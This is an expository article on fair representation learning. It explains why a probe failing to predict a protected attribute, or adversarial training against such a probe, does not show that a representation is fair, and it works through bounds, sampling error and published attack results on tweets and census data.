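# Can a learned representation be shown to be fair to a protected group? What probes and adversarial training can and cannot establish

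## Representations, probes and the claim that a representation is fair

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove discrimination from data before anyone uses it to make decisions. Its methods convert each person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation. The representation should keep information that helps prediction without revealing a protected attribute, meaning membership of a group, such as a race or gender, that decisions should not disadvantage. Developers usually check this by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the representation. If the classifier does no better than chance, they report that the information about the attribute has been removed, and often that the representation is fair. The conclusion that it is fair depends on several separate claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

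### From a loan file to a vector

Suppose a credit bureau holds a file X on each loan applicant: income, past repayments, address, perhaps a covering letter. The bureau runs the file through an encoder f, usually a neural network, and sends the bank only the output, a vector of, say, fifty numbers. This vector is the representation, Z = f(X). The bank knows which of its earlier borrowers repaid, and this is the task label Y, with 1 for repayment and 0 for default. It trains a classifier g to predict Y from Z, and uses the prediction Ŷ = g(Z) to decide who gets a loan. A is the applicant's protected group. The fifty numbers need not correspond to anything a loan officer could name, so nobody can tell by looking at them whether they still contain information about A.

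If the bureau only deleted the column that records A, instead of using an encoder, other features could still predict A. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it for that reason. The classic example is redlining, in which a lender refuses whole neighbourhoods and so can discriminate by race without asking about it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists redlining as a form of discrimination by "redundant encoding". *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from hiring, where Amazon's experimental recruiting software reportedly marked down résumés that contained terms like "women's".

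Many weak hints that together reveal A are harder to spot than an address or a telltale word. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals almost nothing, but a browsing history contains a great many such features. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean differs between the groups by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the features are independent within each group, the best possible guess of A from n features is right with probability Φ(0.05√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. That probability is 52% for one feature, 69% for a hundred and 94% for a thousand, even after the column for A is deleted.

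An encoder can record a protected attribute A in its representation Z without being trained to, so removing A takes deliberate work. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) took DeepMoji, an existing encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji suits a sentence, and trained new classifiers on its vectors. The classifiers recovered the writer's race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age bracket with 67.1%, where guessing gives about 50%. The race figure is probably somewhat high, because the race labels came from a model that looked at the words in the tweets.

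### The promise of reusable fair data

The idea of giving that work to a separate party goes back to Dwork and colleagues. Their example was an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments. A credit card company then used the segments to choose which card to show each visitor. They called the network the data owner and trusted it. The card company was the vendor, and they assumed nothing about its motives.

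In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues turned this division of labour into a learning method. An impartial party builds the mapping from people to representations once, and vendors then train any model on its output, for any purpose. Zemel and colleagues wrote that such a representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

Fair representations are attractive because one party can clean the data and another can use it. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, give the example of lending, where a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank makes the decisions and a government authority oversees the process. The bank can keep its repayment records private because the bureau does not need them to clean the data. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a workshop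 of about fifty experts, describe the product as data that others may in principle use "without any risk of disparate outcomes". Cerrato and colleagues argue that this separation of roles is the only advantage peculiar to fair representations. A developer who only wants fair decisions from a single model has simpler and better understood tools. If the cleaned data cannot be safely reused, much of the reason for the approach is lost.

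The 2013 method worked as follows. The encoder gave each person a set of probabilities over K prototypes, which are reference points in the space of the original data, with nearer prototypes getting higher probability. Training balanced three aims. The prototypes should allow a rough reconstruction of the person's record, they should predict the task label, and each prototype should be equally likely in both groups:

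P(Z = k | A = 1) = P(Z = k | A = 0) for every prototype k.

On Adult, a census dataset with income as the task label and gender as A, the largest remaining gap for any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues also tested reuse by fitting a linear predictor of age to a representation trained for the income task. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear predictor built on the raw data, while the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was more than 97% smaller.

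These results were good for the time, but they don't establish the promised fairness for any classifier. The fairness proof and the reuse test cover only a vendor whose score is a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities. Suppose there are two prototypes, and everyone in one group has the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of the other group has (1, 0) and half has (0, 1). The group averages match, but a bank that approves everyone whose first probability exceeds 0.9 will approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. Cerrato and colleagues later ran an automated search over many kinds of classifier on representations from eight methods, including this 2013 method, across six datasets. For this method and three others, they found classifiers that predicted the protected attribute well above chance at many settings.

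### Probes, adversaries and attackers

A probe is a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the representation and used as a test. The technique comes mostly from research on language models, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews its history. The researcher freezes a trained model, collects its internal vectors and trains a second classifier, usually a small one, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy was the interesting result in that research, but developers working on fairness hope for low accuracy. This makes the strength of the probe matter much more, because a weak probe can miss information that the representation contains.

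A probe's accuracy is low only in comparison with what it could score by guessing. If 80% of applicants belong to one group, a probe that always predicts that group scores 80% without using the representation at all. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the probe's accuracy in each group, so that chance is 50% for two groups of any size. Zemel and colleagues ran their own linear probe and found that its accuracy dropped markedly towards 50%, but they cautioned that the finding was "specific to the method of predicting" the attribute.

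An adversary is a probe trained together with the encoder. The adversary learns to predict A from Z, while the encoder learns to make that prediction worse and keep Z useful for the task. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) explain the design by contrasting an indifferent bank, which cares about accurate predictions but not fairness, with an adversarial bank, which tries to discriminate and is represented in training by the adversary. They reason that if the adversarial bank cannot discriminate, the indifferent bank will not do so by accident, and they prove a bound to that effect for the best possible adversary.

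An attacker is a new classifier trained on the encoder's vectors after the encoder has been fixed, then tested on how well it predicts A for people it was not trained on. A bank that has bought the data could train such a classifier. Elazar and Goldberg used attackers to check on adversaries, and they say a representation leaks the attribute when some classifier can recover it at better than chance. The adversary's accuracy and the attacker's accuracy are easy to confuse in a results table because both are near or above 50%, but the encoder was trained only against the adversary.

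### Three criteria for a fair decision

Probes, adversaries and attackers all test the representation Z, but fairness is a property people want from the bank's decisions. There are several ways to define it.

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve each group at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced as an alternative, requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. This is equivalent to equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. Calibration by group applies to the score behind the decision, and requires that in every group, a share r of the applicants with score r go on to repay. If a score of 0.8 corresponds to 80% repayment in one group and 65% in the other, the score is miscalibrated for the second group.

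The table applies all three to an invented bank with 100 applicants from each group. The base rate, the share who would repay, is 60% in one group and 40% in the other.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | Equalized odds: holds |
| Approved, among those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | Equalized odds: holds |
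| Approved, among all applicants | 56 of 100 (56%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | Demographic parity: fails |
| Repay, among those approved | 48 of 56 (86%) | 32 of 44 (73%) | Calibration by group: fails |

(The last row treats approval as a score with only two values. No single value can match both 86% and 73%.)

The failures in the table are not a quirk of the numbers. Write p for a group's base rate, t for the share of repayers the bank approves and e for the share of defaulters it approves. The share of approved applicants who repay is then

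t·p / (t·p + e·(1 − p)).

If t and e are each positive and the same in both groups but p differs, this share must differ too. The textbook chapter *Classification* proves more generally that when base rates differ, a classifier that wrongly approves anyone cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration by group. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration when base rates differ and, if the label is yes-or-no, with equalized odds unless the decision is independent of who repays. A developer's claim that a representation is fair is therefore incomplete unless the developer names the criterion.

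### From a failed probe to a fair representation

According to Cerrato and colleagues, researchers in the field usually train classifiers on Z, check whether they do much better than random guessing, and treat a near-chance result as evidence that the method works. Language researchers have reasoned the same way. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues, whom Belinkov also quotes, drew the same conclusion in 2017 but then softened it to "not encoded in a useful way". The softer version does little to reassure a bureau that sells data to strangers, because the bureau does not know how they will use the data.

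The argument from a failed probe to the promise of 2013 has four steps, each listed below with one way it could fail.

1. A probe cannot predict A from Z. The probe may simply be a poor one, and McNamara and colleagues point out that a data user who cares only about accuracy can have an incentive to choose a weak learner that makes the representation look fair.

2. So Z carries no information about A. A different classifier may recover what this probe missed, and Chouldechova and Roth warn of exactly this where later users have stronger models than the developers had.

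3. So decisions computed from Z treat the groups alike. Approval rates can match while creditworthy applicants in one group still face more refusals than creditworthy applicants in the other.

4. So the representation is fair, here and wherever anyone uses it. Equal treatment by one criterion may be the wrong aim for a particular decision, and a new task or population can bring out group differences that the original data never showed.

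## What independence guarantees and why a failed probe does not show it

A representation carries no information about a protected attribute when it has the same distribution in every group. Statisticians call this independence. For two groups it means

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) for every set S of possible vectors.

The condition applies to all fifty numbers in the credit bureau's vector together, so checking them one at a time can miss a violation. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either group. In group 0 the two numbers always match, and in group 1 they always differ. Someone who sees both numbers can identify the group with certainty, even though neither number alone gives any information about it.

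### Independence gives demographic parity

Suppose a representation Z is independent of the protected attribute A, and a bank uses a classifier g to decide loans from Z alone. If S is the set of vectors that g approves, the approval rate in group a is P(Z ∈ S | A = a). Independence makes this probability the same for both groups, which is what demographic parity requires. The same holds if the bank approves each vector with some probability, because each group's approval rate is then the average of that probability over the group's distribution of Z, and the two distributions are identical.

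The proof holds however g works and whatever the bank wants to predict, so it covers a neural network, a clerk with a lookup table and a bank that is trying to discriminate. The converse also holds. If every possible decision rule on Z satisfies demographic parity, then Z is independent of A, because every set S defines a decision rule. The guarantee requires the bank to decide from Z alone. If the bank also uses the applicant's address, the vector and the address together may reveal the group even though the vector alone doesn't.

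### The largest possible gap in approval rates

Encoders trained on real data rarely achieve exact independence, so it matters how unequal decisions can become when Z reveals a little about A. Let BA* be the highest balanced accuracy that any predictor of A from Z can reach. Then for every classifier the bank could use,

gap in approval rates ≤ 2 × BA* − 1.

The proof turns the bank's decision into a guess about the applicant's group.

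1. Take any decision rule. Call its approval rates r₀ and r₁, and number the groups so that r₁ is at least as large as r₀. The gap is r₁ − r₀.
2. Guess "group 1" for everyone the bank approves and "group 0" for everyone it refuses. This guess is right for a share r₁ of group 1 and a share 1 − r₀ of group 0.
3. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (r₁ + 1 − r₀)/2, so the gap equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.
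4. No predictor has a balanced accuracy above BA*, so the gap cannot exceed 2 × BA* − 1.

A bank can reach this limit by taking the best predictor of A and approving everyone the predictor places in group 1. Step 3 then gives a gap of exactly 2 × BA* − 1. This is the largest gap any decision rule can produce, and lowering the limit would require restricting what the bank may do.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any one set. Every set of vectors is a decision rule, so the worst gap equals the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) gives the highest balanced accuracy any predictor of the group can reach as BA* = ½ + ½ × total variation distance. For each vector, the best predictor guesses the group in which that vector is more common.

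Here is a representation with only three possible values.

| Value of Z | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | Group 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | Group 1 |

Adding the larger share in each row and halving the total gives BA* = (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. The worst gap is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. A bank that approves only people with value c produces this gap, with approval rates of 20% and 30%. Of the eight possible rules, four have a gap of 10 percentage points and four have none.

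### Differences and ratios

Work linking the prediction of group membership to discrimination began with a ratio of selection rates. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues used a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that treats a selection process as suspect if the minority's selection rate is 80% or less of the majority's. They showed that if a rule fails this test and selects a share β of the minority, its decisions predict group membership with a balanced accuracy of at least ½ + β/8. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the result to ratios other than 80%. McNamara and colleagues then proved the bound on the difference in rates for every decision made from a representation, and Madras and colleagues used it to justify training an encoder against an adversary.

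Ratios of selection rates are much harder to protect than differences. If an employer selects 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, the ratio is 80% and its decisions predict the group with 55% balanced accuracy. If it selects 2% and 2.5%, the ratio is still 80%, but the balanced accuracy is only 50.25%. Feldman and colleagues noticed that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it does not intend to hire, which lowers the minority's selection rate and makes the discrimination harder to detect. McNamara and colleagues proved that the worst ratio depends on the value of Z that reveals the most about group membership, however rare that value is. Suppose one person in a thousand in group 1 has a vector that never occurs in group 0, and the groups are otherwise alike. BA* is then 50.05%, yet a bank that approves only those people approves nobody in group 0.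 A correct proof that BA* is near 50% therefore protects against large differences in approval rates but leaves highly selective decisions, such as hiring for a few senior posts, largely unprotected.

### A probe gives only a lower bound

The bound depends on BA*, the accuracy of the best possible predictor, but a developer knows only the accuracy of the probe they trained, which can be equal to BA* or lower. If the probe beats chance on new people by more than luck would explain, the representation leaks the attribute. If the probe scores 50%, BA* could still be anything from 50% to 100%.

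The attacker that Elazar and Goldberg trained on their encoder's vectors reached 56.0% accuracy, with groups of equal size. Approving everyone the attacker places in one group would therefore produce a gap of about 12 points between the groups' approval rates, though a bank that only wants to predict repayment may end up with a much smaller gap. An adversary with the same architecture had scored 49.0% on the same vectors, so a developer who put that figure into the formula would have expected almost no gap.

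Researchers have often used a trained probe's accuracy where the theorem requires the highest accuracy any probe could reach. Feldman and colleagues proposed a certificate that a dataset cannot produce disparate impact, and its proof assumes the best possible classifier. Finding that classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general, so they used a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that minimises an easier substitute for the error. They observed that a better classifier makes a more sensitive detector, which means a weak one can certify data that a better one would reject. Jovanović and colleagues similarly criticise McNamara and colleagues and Madras and colleagues for proving sound bounds in terms of the best adversary and then approximating that adversary with a small neural network. Computing a valid bound from a finite dataset requires a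 method that restricts the encoder itself.

### How a probe can miss information

Sometimes a probe fails because no classifier of its kind could succeed. In the example of the two numbers that match or differ, logistic regression, a standard linear probe, gives both numbers zero weight and assigns everyone a 50% chance of belonging to each group, however much data it has, even though a rule that checks whether the numbers match is always right.

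The same thing happens with trained representations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trained representations to defeat one family of predictors and attacked them with another. In one case the predictor they trained against was a weighted vote among training examples. The groups then looked more evenly mixed in a plot, but a two-layer network still reached an AUC of 0.857. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.)

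For this reason, researchers now often test a representation with several kinds of classifier. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests an erasure method, which changes a finished representation to prevent classifiers from recovering the attribute. On one set of tweets with groups of almost equal size, a four-layer network recovered the attribute with 52.9% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, reached 57.3%. On a second set of tweets the network did better, so neither classifier is a sufficient test on its own. The paper treats accuracy within about 7 points of chance as support for its method, but when the groups are equal in size, accuracy 7 points above chance allows a 14-point gap in approval rates.

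Poor optimisation can also make a probe fail. A network may be capable of predicting the group well, but training starts from random weights, improves them in small steps, and can stop at a bad solution. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that with neural networks one cannot necessarily find the best model in the family. The developer should therefore repeat the training and report the best run, since every run gives a lower bound on the best performance that kind of network can reach. They should choose that run using data separate from the test set, because the best of many scores on one test set is partly luck.

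A newer approach tests whether a powerful network can memorise the group of each person in its training data. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that a network with five hidden layers fell to near-chance accuracy on its own training data, and concludes that the erasure was complete. This is stronger evidence than low accuracy on new people, because memorising does not require a pattern that generalises. But a lookup table can memorise any dataset in which no two people from different groups have exactly the same vector. If the vectors were distinct, the network failed because of its design or training, perhaps because the erasure had moved the vectors very close together.

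A third cause is too little training data. In the browsing history example from the previous section, the best possible guess from a thousand features is right 94% of the time. Suppose a probe weights each feature by the difference between the group averages in its training data. With 50 people from each group, it is right only about 76% of the time, because most of the differences it measures are noise. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) warns of lost sensitivity when samples are small, vectors are long and the signal is weak. A more flexible classifier can make the shortage worse. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) explains that flexible classifiers miss fewer patterns but need more training data, which leaves fewer people for the test.

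Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out how much data an audit of a language model needs when only some texts mention a demographic group. They assume that the texts that do mention one form two clusters, with centres s standard deviations apart, and that the other texts reveal nothing. A linear probe on n texts can then detect the difference only if the share of texts that mention a group is above roughly

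2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n),

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the false alarm rate and the detection rate the auditor wants. For a 5% false alarm rate, an 80% detection rate and clusters one standard deviation apart, the formula gives about half of all texts when n is 100 and about 16% when n is 1,000. Below that share, Hai and Li argue, an auditor should report that the audit was underpowered and not that the model is unbiased.

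### Sampling error in the probe's score

Even with a fixed probe, the test set gives only an estimate of the probe's accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that if the representation is independent of the attribute and the groups are of equal size, the measured accuracy on n test cases is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). A 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% therefore extends 0.98/√n on each side.

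| Test cases | 95% interval for the probe's accuracy | Largest gap in approval rates consistent with the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 2.0 points |

The last column is the gap that would result if the bank used this probe as its decision rule. A stronger probe could reveal a larger gap, and testing the weaker probe on more cases would not rule that out.

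Small minorities make the estimate less precise. The standard error of balanced accuracy, which *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) gives, is

½ × √(e₀(1 − e₀)/n₀ + e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁),

where e is the probe's error rate in each group and n is the number of test cases from that group. If only 100 of the 1,000 test cases come from the minority, the interval around 50% grows to 5.2 points on each side, and the consistent gap grows to about 10 points. The total number of test cases can therefore make an audit look more precise than it is.

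Developers sometimes report only that a probe was "not significantly better than chance". Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for how often such a test detects a real difference. If a probe's true accuracy is 52%, which corresponds to a 4-point gap, a test at the usual 5% significance level detects the difference about 35% of the time with 1,000 test cases and 99% of the time with 10,000. For the employer that selects 2% of one group and 2.5% of the other, guessing someone's group from the decisions beats chance by only a quarter of a point. A developer would need more than 150,000 test cases just to get the margin of error that small.

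### Does information matter if nobody can extract it?

A defender of probes can reply that BA* is the wrong target because it allows for a predictor with unlimited computing power, which no bank has. Suppose an encoder appends each applicant's group to the vector, encrypted with a strong modern cipher whose key nobody outside the bureau has. The vector then determines the group in principle, so BA* is 100% and the theorem allows a gap of 100 points. But no bank could break the cipher in practice, and the appended text would not help anyone discriminate.

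Xu and colleagues use encryption to motivate a definition of information that depends on who is looking. Choose a family V of predictors that the user can run. Let H_V(A) be the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach without seeing Z, and let H_V(A | Z) be the lowest they can reach with it. (Log loss penalises a predictor for giving low probability to the true group.) The usable information about A in Z is

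I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which is zero only when Z and A are independent. For a smaller family, it can be zero even when Z determines A. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the family is simple enough, a developer can estimate its usable information from a sample of size n, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A failed probe can then support the claim that predictors in this family can extract almost nothing about A from Z.

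This is a good answer when the developer knows which classifiers will run on the representation, because the bound still holds within a restricted family. If the probe's family contains every rule the bank might use, along with the opposite of each rule, none of those rules can have a gap larger than twice the family's best balanced accuracy, minus 1. A company that keeps its vectors private and runs one known type of classifier on them could make this argument. It would still need to show that its probe comes close to the best in the family, which is realistic for some linear models but much harder for neural networks.

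It would also need to measure balanced accuracy, since zero usable information does not guarantee a small gap between the groups. In the example where the two numbers match for group 0 and differ for group 1, logistic regression can extract no usable information about the group. But a bank that refuses only applicants whose numbers are both 0 uses a linear rule and approves half of group 0 and all of group 1.

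The restriction is hard to maintain once others have the vectors, because computation can create usable information, as decryption does. In the same example, a bank that adds a third column containing the product of the two numbers can recover the group perfectly with logistic regression. Encryption withstands this because cryptographers have strong reasons to think that nobody can feasibly compute the inverse. For an ordinary encoder, the only evidence is that the attacks tried so far have failed. Chouldechova and Roth point out that later users' stronger models are also a problem for auditors and regulators, who have to certify the data. A credit bureau's customers can also keep the vectors and attack them again later with better models.

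## Why adversarial training leaves the attribute recoverable

A probe's failure to recover the protected attribute is especially weak evidence that the attribute is gone when the developer trained the encoder to defeat that same probe. Adversarial training does this, using a probe called the adversary. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) calls adversarial training perhaps the most prominent way to learn fair representations. The adversary's accuracy often falls close to chance during training, but classifiers trained afterwards on the same vectors usually predict the attribute more accurately.

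### The training game

The method trains three networks together: the encoder f, the task classifier g, which predicts Y from Z, and the adversary h, which predicts A from Z. Write L_Y for the task classifier's loss and L_A for the adversary's loss, where a lower loss means better predictions. The developer trains h to minimise L_A, and trains f and g to minimise

L_Y − λ L_A.

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's score improves when the adversary does badly. The weight λ sets how much this counts relative to the task. Training repeats four steps, each time with a small batch of people.

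1. The encoder computes a vector for each person in the batch.
2. The task classifier predicts Y from these vectors, and the adversary predicts A from them.
3. The training program adjusts the weights of both classifiers to reduce their own losses.
4. It adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce L_Y and increase L_A.

Step 4 is awkward for standard software, which only reduces losses. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoder's vectors to the adversary unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient sent back to the encoder by −λ. This gradient is the rate at which the adversary's loss would change as each encoder weight increased. If the gradient for one weight is −0.3, increasing that weight would reduce the adversary's loss, so ordinary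 training would increase it and make A easier to predict. With λ = 0.5, the layer turns −0.3 into +0.15, and the program reduces the weight instead.

Ganin and Lempitsky, who weren't working on fairness, wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another kind, such as photographs. Their adversary tried to tell the two kinds apart. They could judge success by the classifier's accuracy on the new pictures, so it mattered little if another classifier could still tell which kind a picture was. A credit bureau that sells its vectors, however, has to worry that another classifier might recover the protected attribute from them.

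### Why the adversary's score misleads

Ganin and Lempitsky point out that the adversary's loss measures the difference between the two groups' vectors only if the adversary is the best possible one, and that the vectors keep changing during training. The adversary is therefore always training on vectors that the encoder is about to change.

A very small version of the game shows how badly this can go. Suppose Z is a single number whose average is higher in group 1 than in group 0 by an amount m, which may be negative. The adversary has one weight, w. If w is positive it guesses group 1 for high values of Z, and if w is negative it guesses group 1 for low values. At each small step the program moves w in the direction of m, to help the adversary, and moves m in the direction of −w, to hurt it. Starting from m = 1 and w = 0, this gives

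m = cos t, w = sin t,

where t is the training time. The two values go round in a circle and never settle. The adversary is right more often than chance while m and w have the same sign, which is half the time, and wrong more often than chance for the other half. Its average accuracy over a cycle is exactly 50%. But m is almost never zero, so if the developer stops training and freezes the encoder, a new attacker can nearly always learn which group has the higher values. Real networks don't move in neat circles, but the same thing can happen: the encoder rearranges the information faster than the adversary can follow.

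Even an adversary that kept up would give only a lower bound on BA*, the accuracy of the best possible predictor, so training may push the bound down and leave BA* itself where it was. (An adversary may also rely on features that merely accompany the attribute, a problem the next section takes up.)

Balunović and colleagues built an artificial dataset to test whether adversarial training finds a good solution when one is known to exist. Each person has two features, and the two groups form mirror-image pairs of clusters. If the encoder multiplies both features by −1 for everyone in group 1 and leaves group 0 alone, the groups become indistinguishable and the task label is still almost perfectly predictable. The researchers ran adversarial training 100 times from random starting weights. The results varied greatly, and the attribute usually remained recoverable.

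### The experiment on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg tested the method on text in 2018. They removed emojis and user names from tweets. One task was to predict whether the missing emojis had been positive or negative, and another was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user. For race they used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from a large corpus, and for gender and age they used 160,000 and 10,000 tweets by 436 people. They balanced every set so that guessing scores 50% on both the task and the attribute, and the task label doesn't help predict the group.

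The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and returns one vector. The adversary and the later attacker had the same design, a small network with one hidden layer. Both were trained on the same tweets, which is the hardest case for the attacker because the encoder had been trained to hide the attribute in those tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Attacker's lead over the adversary |
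|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 points |

(In the first row the adversary scored 49.0%. The lead counts this as 51.0%, because anyone can reverse the guesses of a classifier that is wrong more often than chance.)

Adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable information about race in the sentiment task but very little of the information about gender. The most worrying result is for race in the mention task, where an attacker still guessed correctly 63.1% of the time. A decision rule that copied those guesses would approve the two groups at rates 26 points apart.

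Elazar and Goldberg found that attackers could recover the attribute even from the encoder's representations of its own training tweets. They trained attackers on 90% of these tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. If the attribute was recoverable from new tweets only because the encoder and adversary had memorised the training tweets, these attackers should have scored 50%.

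Average accuracy also doesn't show how unevenly the leak affects people. The researchers repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times from different starting weights, with a new attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. Many of those tweets contained distinctive spellings or grammar. Their words were also rarer in the training data, which fits the researchers' guess that the encoder had too few examples of rare words to learn to disguise them.

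### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Strengthening the adversary did not reliably make the attribute harder to recover when Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of 500 to 8,000 units instead of 300. For race in the sentiment task, none of these sizes reduced the attacker's accuracy. For gender, the largest adversary worked best, reducing the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, the best adversary had 500 units, and one with 5,000 made the leak worse than using no adversary. A developer couldn't have predicted the best size and would have needed an attacker to find it.

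Raising λ had similarly mixed effects. For age, λ = 5 lowered the attacker's accuracy to 53.2% but also lowered task accuracy by 3.5 points. For race in the sentiment task, the same value stopped the network from learning the task.

Using several adversaries at once worked somewhat better. With two, the attacker on race in the sentiment task reached 57.4%, slightly more than with one, but with five it reached 54.8%, the lowest figure for that pair in any configuration. However, with five adversaries the task classifier guessed at random for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the researchers could not train it. They also tried restarting the adversary from scratch at intervals and training it for a while before the encoder began training against it. Neither helped more than the other methods, although both seem like sensible remedies for an adversary that lags behind.

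Adversarial training probably looks more effective on the balanced data than it would in most real decisions, because groups usually differ in how often they have the outcome of interest. When the researchers skewed the training tweets so that each race had a different mix of positive and negative sentiment, an attacker scored 73.5% without adversarial training, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Every larger adversary they tried gave a worse result than the standard one.

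### Did the attackers learn real group differences?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) noted that the training and test tweets were random parts of one sample, so an attacker could succeed by learning quirks of that sample. They argued that such quirks would not bias decisions about people outside it.

The researchers repeated the gender and age experiments with test tweets by people who didn't appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers predicted gender with 53.7% accuracy and age with 53.5%, both still significantly above chance. They then applied the same attackers to texts from other sources. For gender, accuracy was 52.6% on tweets by 100 new authors, 50.7% on another set of tweets, and about 50% or lower on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. For age, it was close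 to 50% on reviews and social media, but 55.1% on blogs.

This is a serious criticism of the gender and age results. The original 160,000 training tweets came from only 436 people, about 370 tweets each on average, so an attacker had plenty of opportunity to learn how particular people write. The evidence is also weaker than the number of tweets suggests. If the people who wrote Barrett and colleagues' 10,000 test tweets also averaged 370 each, there were only about 30 of them, and a score of 53.7% could depend a good deal on which 30 they were.

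The criticism is weaker for race, which Barrett and colleagues did not retest. Elazar and Goldberg had applied their attacker for race in the sentiment task to 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, and its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. An attacker that relied on chance patterns in the original sample should have done worse. The corpus behind the race data also has 2.8 million users, which makes it much harder to learn individual habits. But the new tweets came from that same corpus, with its word-based race labels, so the result shows that race as labeled there remained in the vectors, not that the same attacker would work on blogs or job applications.

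An attacker's failure on a new population may also be weaker evidence that the attribute is gone than it seems. Barrett and colleagues trained their attackers on one set of tweets and tested them elsewhere, but a bank could train a new attacker on its own customers if it knew the group of some of them. Without any adversarial training, an attacker recovered age with 67.9% accuracy from tweets by new authors in the original dataset, but the same attacker scored about 50% to 51% on every other source. Few people would conclude that this encoder, which had not been trained to hide age, contained no information about age in blogs. Barrett and colleagues describe their contribution as methodological and "orthogonal" to the finding that adversarial training does not always work.

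### Attacks on many methods

The leak also occurs outside text. Balunović and colleagues attacked three adversarial methods on the Adult census data by trying to recover gender, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Adversary of the kind used in training | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |

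LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer of only 8 units, and the attack used three layers of 200. For the other two methods, simple preprocessing of the vectors was enough. MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, which avoids rewarding it for confident wrong guesses, but its perfect-looking score hid the largest leak of the three. (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, give 69.5% for MaxEnt-ARL's training adversary in their version of this comparison, and the same 85.2% for the attack.)

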